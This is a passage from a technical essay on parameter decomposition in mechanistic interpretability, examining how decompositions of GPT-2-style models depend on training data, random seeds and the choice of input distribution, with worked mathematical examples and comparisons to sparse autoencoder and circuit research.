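The two counts don't show how the 77 relate to the 1,708. If a targeted subcomponent $UV^\top$ is a merger, its output on the target inputs should be the sum of the outputs of a group $G$ of full-data subcomponents:

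$$U\,(V^\top x)\approx\sum_{c\in G}U_c\,(V_c^\top x).$$

One could search for a small group that satisfies this for each of the 77. Finding such groups would mean that the run on narrow data had mostly combined existing parts. If no such groups existed, the two runs would have divided the computation in different places.

### Five reasons for a difference

Vigouroux and Sharkey list five reasons why a targeted run may not find the subcomponents of the full decomposition. Most of them can also make two seeds disagree on the same data:

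| Reason | Can seeds differ on the same data? | What can the choice of data change? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful parts | Yes, if the ablation test is too weak | Narrow data allow more false solutions |
| Drift | Yes | More varied inputs may limit it |
| Mechanisms of higher rank | Yes | Narrow data select a slice |
| Merging | Mainly in borderline cases | The data determine which mechanisms occur apart |
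| Incomplete training | Yes | Rare mechanisms get fewer examples |

*Unfaithful parts* reproduce the right outputs by a different computation from the network's own. They are mainly a failure of the method, which adversarial ablation is meant to prevent, but narrow data also make them more likely, as in the two-sentence decomposition of GPT-2.

*Drift* means that the parts do the right job but communicate through slightly different directions. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key. If a decomposition rotates the outputs of both matrices by the same rotation $R$, the score stays the same:

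$$(RW_Qx)^\top(RW_Kx')=x^\top W_Q^\top R^\top R\,W_Kx'=(W_Qx)^\top(W_Kx').$$

Adversarial ablation should prevent the $U$ vectors of the query and key matrices from rotating together, because a partly ablated key matrix still has to work with the original query matrix. Yet Vigouroux and Sharkey consistently find that these vectors agree less well between decompositions than the others do. This suggests drift, since incomplete training alone would not obviously affect these vectors more than the rest. Vigouroux and Sharkey suspect similar drift between the two matrices of each MLP. A study of the data should therefore report the query and key $U$ vectors separately, or compare the dot products of query and key write directions, which a joint rotation leaves unchanged.

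*Merging* is the clearest effect of the data. Runs with different seeds would usually produce the same merger, so rerunning with a new seed would usually not reveal it.

*Incomplete training* is an effect of the method, and longer training should reduce it. Evidence from sparse autoencoders suggests that this helps only up to a point. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of features that almost never recurred under another seed fell, then levelled off at about 8%.

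### Mechanisms of rank two

*Mechanisms of higher rank* need a closer look, because here two runs can disagree about every subcomponent and both be right. Suppose that a mechanism is the two-by-two identity matrix and that the network needs all of it on every input. For any angle $\varphi$, let $a=(\cos\varphi,\sin\varphi)$ and $b=(-\sin\varphi,\cos\varphi)$. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=aa^\top+bb^\top .$$

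Every angle gives an exact split into two rank-one parts that are always active together, so no term in the loss depends on the angle. If one run ends at $\varphi=0$ and another at $45°$, the best match between their parts has a similarity of 0.71 for the vectors and 0.5 for the matrices. The matrix similarity averages about 0.82 over random angles.

The scores fall quickly as the rank rises. For an identity matrix of rank 16, split along random perpendicular directions, the expected best match is about 0.53 for the vectors and 0.28 for the matrices. These are close to the scores of the five VPD runs, so those runs could in principle have found the same mechanisms. If they did, grouping the subcomponents correctly should have brought the similarity close to 1, but it reached only 0.32. Either the grouping procedure did not find the right groups, or the runs also disagree for other reasons.

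For such mechanisms one should compare the subspaces that the parts span. Let $P$ and $P'$ be the matrices that project onto the spans of the read directions in two runs, both of dimension $r$. Their overlap,

$$\frac1r\operatorname{tr}(PP'),$$

is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. In the example it is 1 for every pair of angles. That is unavoidable in a plane, so this measure needs a baseline too. Two random subspaces of dimension $r$ in a space of dimension $d$ have an average overlap of $r/d$, which is only 0.003 for a plane among 768 dimensions. The sums of the parts also have to agree, since an identity matrix and a quarter-turn have the same subspaces but do different things.

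Bushnaq and colleagues use a related measure to compare attention heads, and calculate that two random heads in their model would have a similarity of 0.143. A second version gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary more. When this version is used to compare decompositions made from different data, the activations should come from one common set of texts, because otherwise the weighting would differ between the decompositions.

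Sparse autoencoders provide some evidence that this kind of ambiguity occurs in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 of them on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, varying only the starting values. About half of the features recurred in nearly every run, and a tenth recurred in almost none. As a group, however, the unstable features spanned much the same subspace each time. In a synthetic test with 100 known features, the 20 that lay in a common plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 almost always recurred.

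The result for GPT-2 is weaker than the synthetic one. The unstable features in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of about 60% of the space, and random subspaces of that size would also overlap by about 60%. Gerasimov and colleagues say that ambiguity within a subspace need not explain every unstable feature.

### Crossing datasets with seeds

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* is the closest existing comparison of the effects of data and seed, and it also concerns sparse autoencoders on GPT-2. With 12,288 features and the same data, about 55% of features matched between two seeds. When only the dataset changed, the lowest match was 6%, between TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, and the web text of RedPajama. The highest was 29%, between RedPajama and the Pile.

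The data thus mattered more than the seed, though the study used only one pair of seeds and allowed several features to match the same one. The number of features also had a large effect. Autoencoders with only 3,072 features shared 71% to 83% of them across seeds, while *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports only about 30% for a much larger autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders describe activations, so they probably depend more on the data than a decomposition whose components must add up to the weights.

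Changing the dataset also changes the sample of texts, and sampling alone can have a large effect. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched three language models for circuits, meaning sets of connections that matter for a task. They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections in both, divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.80 with paraphrased prompts and 0.79 with new datasets of the same general kind. When they randomly resampled the original examples, with some repeated and others left out, it was 0.56. Without this last result, a reader might attribute the whole difference between circuits from different datasets to the change of dataset.

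To separate these causes for parameter decomposition, one would take several datasets and run each with several seeds, keeping the network, the number of slots, the loss settings and the number of steps the same. The effect of the data is then

$$\text{effect}=\bar s_{\text{same data}}-\bar s_{\text{different data}},$$

where each $\bar s$ is the average similarity over pairs of runs with different seeds. Using different seeds in both averages is important. On narrow data, part of each read direction can keep its random starting value, so two runs with the same seed may agree there however different their data are.

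Each dataset needs several runs with different seeds, because the data can also affect how well the runs agree. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Cho and colleagues (2025), who found that sparse autoencoders agreed better across seeds when trained on text written by the model itself. Splitting one dataset in half and decomposing over each half would show how much of a difference between decompositions comes from sampling.

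Three datasets with five seeds each give 15 runs, which form 30 pairs with the same data and 75 with different data. The pairs are not independent, since each run belongs to 14 of them. A simple test is to reassign the runs at random to three groups of five and see how often the difference between same-group and different-group pairs is as large as in the real grouping. There are 126,126 ways to form the groups. With two datasets and two seeds each there are only three, so even the clearest result would have a one-in-three chance of arising by accident. Bushnaq and colleagues already have five runs on the Pile, so adding two datasets would take ten more. Targeted runs would be an easier place to start, since they take 30,000 steps instead of 400,000.

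All the runs should be evaluated on the same mixture of texts. Otherwise a subcomponent may count as alive in one run and not in another only because the first run's dataset contains more of the relevant text. It would also help to freeze the vectors $U$ and $V$ from one dataset and train a new importance network for them on a second dataset. If the frozen subcomponents reconstruct the outputs on the second dataset as well as subcomponents trained on it, with as few active and under the same adversary, they are adequate for both kinds of text, even if the cosine similarity between the two sets is low. If many more of the frozen subcomponents have to be active, training on the second dataset has found parts that training on the first did not.

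## Whether one distribution is the correct one

Comparing runs can show that two datasets lead to different components, but not which components are correct. Deciding that requires a reason to prefer some inputs to others. The options are the text the network was trained on, the inputs it receives in use, every possible input, and whatever inputs suit the purpose of the analysis. One can also doubt that there are any correct components to find.

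### The text that trained the network

The argument for using the training distribution is that training on it produced the network's mechanisms. Training changes the weights only in response to errors on training inputs, so it reinforces a mechanism only for what the mechanism does on those inputs. The network's behavior on other inputs is a by-product of that training.

This view has trouble with a network whose two circuits always worked together in training and come apart in use. Suppose that one matrix contains both circuits,

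$$W=p\,a^\top+q\,b^\top,$$

where the first reads $a$ and writes $p$, and the second reads $b$ and writes $q$. Let $a$ and $b$ have length 1 and stand at right angles. If the two features always occur with equal strength in training, every input is a multiple of $a+b$. The same matrix equals

$$W=\tfrac12(p+q)(a+b)^\top+\tfrac12(p-q)(a-b)^\top .$$

On the training inputs, the first part produces the whole output and the second outputs zero, so VPD's sparsity losses favour this split. When $a$ occurs alone, the matrix needs both parts to output $p$. Someone who deleted the first part, believing it held both circuits, would get $\tfrac12(p-q)$, which is half of the first circuit's effect plus half of the second's in reverse.

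A defender can reply that training would be unlikely to produce such a network. On an input $x$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ has the form $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ depends on the error. If every $x$ is a multiple of $a+b$, plain gradient descent never changes the part of $W$ that acts on $a-b$, which keeps its random starting values. With weight decay, that part shrinks to zero and $W$ ends up as $\tfrac12(p+q)(a+b)^\top$. Given $a$ alone, this network outputs both $p$ and $q$ at half strength. It has one mechanism, and a decomposition over the training data describes it correctly.

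The reply works for a single matrix and perfectly matched features, but not for circuits in different matrices, which training can build separately even if they are always active together. VPD would give these circuits separate subcomponents but group the subcomponents into one component. The reply also fails if an early stage of training separated the circuits and the researcher samples only from a later stage.

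In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, a 2025 podcast interview, Filan used a car to illustrate the same problem. The steering wheel and the speedometer are both at work whenever the car is running, so APD might put them into one component. Sharkey, one of APD's developers, answered that this depends on the function being explained. If that function is getting from A to B and the driver ignores the speed, removing the speedometer changes nothing. Filan pointed out that a mechanic could also put the car on a treadmill and test the speedometer while the steering wheel makes no difference. Sharkey agreed that finding all the distinct mechanisms means looking at all the cases that might distinguish them.

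Cars don't normally run on treadmills, but if a treadmill test can reveal a real difference between two parts of a car, then inputs from outside the training distribution can do the same for a network. A sample of the training text can also miss a behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off. The training distribution is a sensible place to start because it shaped the mechanisms, but it may not be enough to distinguish them all.

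### The inputs met in use

Someone responsible for a deployed model may care little about its training text. The model affects its users through its behavior on their inputs, so a decomposition should be accurate on those inputs, and mechanisms that no user activates are a lower priority.

However, users' inputs vary over time and from place to place. If a bank and a school use the same model, this view implies two decompositions of the same weights. Each could be accurate for its own inputs, but it would be odd to say that the bank's customers determine which mechanisms the weights contain.

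Research on circuits suggests that small changes in wording could matter. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can lead to a substantially different circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that language models, including those with sparse weights, use different circuits for different templates of the same task. The paper also suggests that "tasks" may be an artificial concept, because the concrete data that models process are templates. A decomposition fitted to last month's prompts might therefore fit next month's badly. Rare triggers are also a problem, since a trigger may not occur until after the analysis.

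Users' prompts to a deployed model are better suited to testing a decomposition than to producing one. A researcher can produce the decomposition using broad text and then measure its reconstruction losses on those prompts. If the losses are much higher on the prompts than on the broad text, the broad text lacked something that users need.

### Every possible input, or none

A network's weights stay the same whichever text a researcher picks, so one might want a decomposition that depends only on the weights. A researcher could try to get one by using either no inputs or all possible inputs.

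Decomposing a network without data still involves an implicit choice of distribution. Singular value decomposition, for instance, ranks its parts as if the inputs were white noise. Measures of how freely the weights can vary without affecting the network's performance also depend on data. Bushnaq and colleagues mention one such measure, the learning coefficient, which researchers have defined over both the whole data distribution and a chosen subset.

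The argument for using all inputs is that adding inputs can only divide the parts more finely. Suppose that a network consists of fixed pieces, and that two pieces belong to the same mechanism if they matter on exactly the same inputs. Once an input separates two pieces, no new input can put them back together. As inputs are added, the grouping therefore gets finer and approaches a limit that doesn't depend on the choice of data. Narrow data would then give a coarser version of the true grouping than broad data would.

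The trouble is where this process ends. Take VPD's 9,972 alive subcomponents as the pieces, and suppose that each matters at a random 2% of positions in nonsense text, independently of the others. At one position, a given pair agrees (both matter or neither does) with probability

$$0.02^2+0.98^2=0.9608 .$$

There are about 50 million pairs, and after $n$ positions the expected number that still agree at every position is $50{,}000{,}000\times0.9608^n$. This falls below one at about 440 positions, less than the length of a single text in VPD's training. From then on, every piece is probably its own group, and the researcher learns nothing from the grouping. Real subcomponents aren't independent, so separating them would take more positions, but a pair stays together only if no possible string of tokens can separate it.

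Groups can be too fine to be useful well before that point. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of large components, such as whole MLP blocks, with circuits made of single neurons. The large-component circuits were consistent within a task but overlapped too much between tasks to be specific to any of them. The neuron circuits were specific to a task but not consistent within it, and the study concludes that they are too fine-grained to characterise a task in general.

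The refinement argument also assumes that the pieces and the rule for grouping them stay fixed, but in parameter decomposition neither stays fixed. In the two-by-two example, adding enough inputs with a single nonzero number replaces the diagonal parts with parts along the axes, and neither split is a refinement of the other. VPD's grouping procedure can even merge subcomponents when data are added. Suppose two subcomponents each matter at 100 positions and share 30 of them. The probability that one matters when the other does is 0.3, which is too low to merge them when the threshold is set to one half. If we add text in which they matter together at 100 more positions, the probability rises to $130/200=0.65$ and the procedure merges them.

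"All inputs" doesn't specify a distribution either. The ablation test can apply to every input without weighting, but many decompositions may pass it, and VPD chooses among them by the average number of important parts, which depends on how the inputs are weighted. There are $50{,}277^{512}$ texts of 512 tokens, or about $10^{2407}$, and nearly all are strings of random tokens. If all of them counted equally, the decomposition would have few important parts on random tokens but might have many on English. Giving English more weight would again require choosing a distribution.

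Sharkey's position lies between this one and the first. Sharkey told Filan that dependence on the input distribution is in some sense unavoidable, because what a network does depends on its inputs, and recommended interpreting networks over as large a distribution as possible. Sharkey thinks a good method applied to Meta's Llama 3 should ideally give the same result on the model's training data, a permuted version of that data, and a large enough subset of it, but expects that sufficiently adversarial subsets would still break the method.

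That aim is more modest than independence from the data, and it is testable. It also allows for networks that can't be decomposed on any reasonable inputs. In a small network trained on modular arithmetic, all the mechanisms may be active on every problem, in which case APD would return the original network as a single part. Sharkey accepts this consequence. Using nonsense inputs might divide such a network further, but the new parts wouldn't help explain how it does arithmetic.

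### Describing the data instead of the model

Part of the appeal of parameter decomposition comes from a criticism of methods that decompose activations. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue that these methods are likely to find features of the activations, which summarise the activations' statistics, when researchers want features of the model, which the model's own computations use. They suspect that the model has a true set of features regardless of the data used to study it, and note that the features found by sparse autoencoders depend heavily on the dataset. Parameter decomposition also uses data to study a network, so it is worth testing whether the same criticism applies.

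Parameter decomposition does well on two of their examples. In one, a network receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but processes them as if they were unrelated. An activation method may find the curve. Parameter decomposition does not favor representing it for its own sake, because the method evaluates parts by the network's output. In the other example, ten neurons together approximate $x^2$. The activations have ten dimensions, but the next layer uses only one, and nothing in the activations distinguishes it from the rest. The example is trivial for parameter decomposition because the matrices on both sides of the neurons have rank one, so there is no choice of components to make.

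In a third example, the activations represent blue squares, blue circles, red squares and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder learns one feature for each of the four combinations, so that only one feature is active at a time instead of two. Chughtai and Bushnaq regard this as a mistake, because the model's own features are colour and shape.

To apply the same test to parameter decomposition, let the first input number be $1$ for blue and $-1$ for red, and the second $1$ for square and $-1$ for circle. A two-by-two identity matrix passes them to two ReLU neurons, so one responds to blue and the other to squares. ReLU neurons turn negative numbers into zero, so a part that only makes an already negative input more negative doesn't change the neuron's output. The split along the axes has one part for colour and one for shape. The diagonal split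 from the first section has one part that reads the sum of the two numbers and one that reads their difference.

| Input | Parts needed: colour and shape | Parts needed: diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square $(1,1)$ | 2 | 1 |
| Blue circle $(1,-1)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Red square $(-1,1)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle $(-1,-1)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.75 |

Both splits are exact and pass every ablation test, but the importance loss is lower for the diagonals. One diagonal responds to blue squares and red circles, and the other to blue circles and red squares. Neither corresponds to anything the two neurons detect. The method selects them because every object in the dataset has both a colour and a shape.

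Adding inputs that have only a colour or only a shape, with the other number at zero, can fix this. For those inputs, the colour-and-shape split needs half a part on average and the diagonal split needs one and a half. The colour-and-shape split needs fewer parts on average over the whole dataset once such inputs make up more than a fifth of it.

The argument against activation methods also applies to parameter decomposition, though in a weaker form. Structure in the data that the network ignores does no harm, but correlations between things the network uses can shape the components. In the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one author agreed that the argument against activation methods isn't conclusive, which is why the title includes "may".

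### The purpose of the analysis

If no distribution is correct in itself, researchers can choose one to suit the purpose of the analysis. Bushnaq and colleagues propose this practical standard for robustness, and Sharkey's answer about the speedometer follows the same thinking. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) likewise ask researchers to specify the phenomenon they want to explain before they choose the kind of object that will explain it.

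Different purposes need different components. To make a model forget CSS, one can leave the mechanisms for hyphens and units merged, because both have to be removed, but to change only how it writes units, one has to separate them. Safety assessments also depend on the inputs. A commenter on Chughtai and Bushnaq's post observed that the same weights might be safe on one set of problems and unsafe on another, so knowing the weights isn't enough to assess safety.

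The purpose also determines what kind of ablation to use. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied 12 neurons that mattered when a small language model answered questions about capital cities. Setting the neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same on every question. The 12 neurons matter for explaining what the model needs in order to answer at all, but they don't seem to matter for explaining how it tells Paris from Stockholm.

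The main objection to choosing data to suit a purpose is that it requires knowing what to look for. Someone searching for an unknown fault can't choose inputs that display it. Sharkey described to Filan a "big data approach" of finding the structure first and asking questions afterwards, which he said can reveal things nobody was looking for. A decomposition over narrow data can't reveal such things outside its target.

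Teams that decompose a model for different purposes may still want to combine their results, which requires that explanations of different inputs can be combined. Bushnaq and colleagues expect this to work because parts that are unimportant on an input can be kept or removed without changing the model's output on that input.

How robust the parts must be depends on how many of them the combined explanation leaves in. An average position needs about 205 of the 9,972 alive subcomponents, which leaves 9,767 that it doesn't need. Suppose that each of these shifts some output by a small amount $\varepsilon$, half of them up and half down. If all of them stay, the shifts cancel. A combined explanation keeps only some of them. If it keeps a random half, the typical error is

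$$\tfrac12\sqrt{9767}\;\varepsilon\approx49\,\varepsilon,$$

but if it happens to keep exactly those that push upwards, the error is about $4{,}900\,\varepsilon$. To hold the error below 0.1, $\varepsilon$ has to be below 0.002 in the first case and below 0.00002 in the second.

In practice, real texts determine which parts stay, so the selections that matter are neither random nor adversarial. They could still be lopsided. For example, the parts needed for Python might all push predictions on English prose in the same direction. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a better adversary might concentrate on such selections, building them from the parts that matter on other texts in the same batch. They don't know whether their current decomposition is robust enough for combining explanations. They also acknowledge that idle circuits slightly influence the output, so a short explanation that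 leaves them out is mostly but not completely faithful.

The argument works only within a single decomposition that has been tested on all the texts involved. Slices from separate targeted runs can overlap, as the five slices of the identity matrix did, and then their sum is wrong. This is a strong practical reason, if the computing budget allows, to decompose once over broad text and then select the components relevant to each purpose. Targeted decomposition is a compromise, since its target is chosen to suit the purpose while its general text guards against side effects elsewhere.

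### Whether there are true mechanisms to find

So far the search for the right data has assumed that a network has definite mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues call parts that meet their requirements strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but a footnote adds that this requires first accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. When Filan asked whether APD finds a true decomposition or just the nicest one available, Sharkey was undecided. He said that even someone who designed a toy network may call one description of it the truth only because it is shorter and simpler than the alternatives.

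Sharkey considered most of the method open to revision. Gradient attributions were a stand-in for some better measure of causal importance, and SPD has since replaced them. The definition of simplicity as a sum of matrix ranks was also negotiable. He regarded decomposing the parameters into directions as fundamental, with the directions, for now, adding up to the original network. Two reasonable definitions of simplicity could favour different parts on the same inputs, in which case no choice of data could determine which parts are the true ones.

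Research on other kinds of explanation gives further reason for doubt. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions and checked every candidate explanation. For XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, they found many circuits that computed the function perfectly, several valid interpretations of a single circuit, and more than one algorithm that matched the network's internal states. XOR has only four possible inputs, and testing on all of them still didn't single out one explanation, which suggests that more data won't always do so. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits also perform the same function in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

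*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that under mild assumptions a task has several accurate circuits with little overlap. The proof treats the evidence for an answer as a sum of contributions from the network's connections. Forty connections have about a trillion subsets. If each connection contributes between $-1$ and $1$, every subset's sum lies between $-40$ and $40$, so many subsets must have nearly the same sum. When the right answer leads by a clear margin, subsets with nearly equal sums give the same prediction.

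Parameter decomposition's stricter test largely protects it from this result. Suppose two separate sets of parts each add up to the right evidence $y$. If the first set explains the output, adding the second must change nothing, but the two together give $2y$. The most likely token stays the same, so a test that compares only the top token would pass. VPD compares the full predictions, so its test would fail because the doubled evidence makes the model too confident. The exception is a network that actually has two parallel paths and a cap on the output.

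The results of Yavuz's main experiment, which also look like evidence against unique mechanisms, can be explained more simply by many neurons contributing to one decision. The questions took two steps, as from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from the question about the first step into the two-step question, which often made the model answer "France". In 17 of the 28 cases where this changed the model's preference, two groups of neurons with no member in common could each change it alone. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so two separate groups could each overturn a preference if their combined effect was at least twice its strength, which is easier when the preference is weak. Two such groups existed in 13 of the 15 cases with weak preferences and in only 4 of the 13 with strong ones, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some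 of the data.

One response to non-uniqueness is to stop demanding a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic stance in which an explanation need only predict the network's behaviour or let people change it. They also note that explanations with different goals can coexist without contradiction. For example, a decomposition for editing CSS need not compete with one for studying grammar. A sceptic who takes this stance comes close to choosing the data by purpose. The successful edits of language models are evidence that decompositions are useful, whatever one thinks of true mechanisms.

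Another response is to look for what stays the same when the data changes. Hu and colleagues recommend checking which aspects of an explanation hold when conditions change, and revising the unit of explanation if the original units don't. They cite work in which the algorithm a circuit carried out stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, while the components carrying it out changed. For parameter decomposition, this would mean varying the data as well as the seed and treating whatever recurs as the best candidate for a real mechanism. Sharkey's ideal for Llama 3 is a test of this kind. In the nearest existing result, 69 of 77 subcomponents recurred when Vigouroux and Sharkey split a pair of prompts, but that change of data is far too small to settle much.

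The structure that stays the same across distributions may be larger than a single part. In the example with colours and shapes, the two parts change completely when the share of single-attribute inputs passes one fifth, but they add up to the same rank-two matrix above and below that threshold. If we looked for what stays the same, we would count the whole matrix as one mechanism and leave open whether to divide it further. But the neurons after the matrix treat colour and shape separately, so evidence from elsewhere in the network could still favour one division, even where the average number of parts favours the other.
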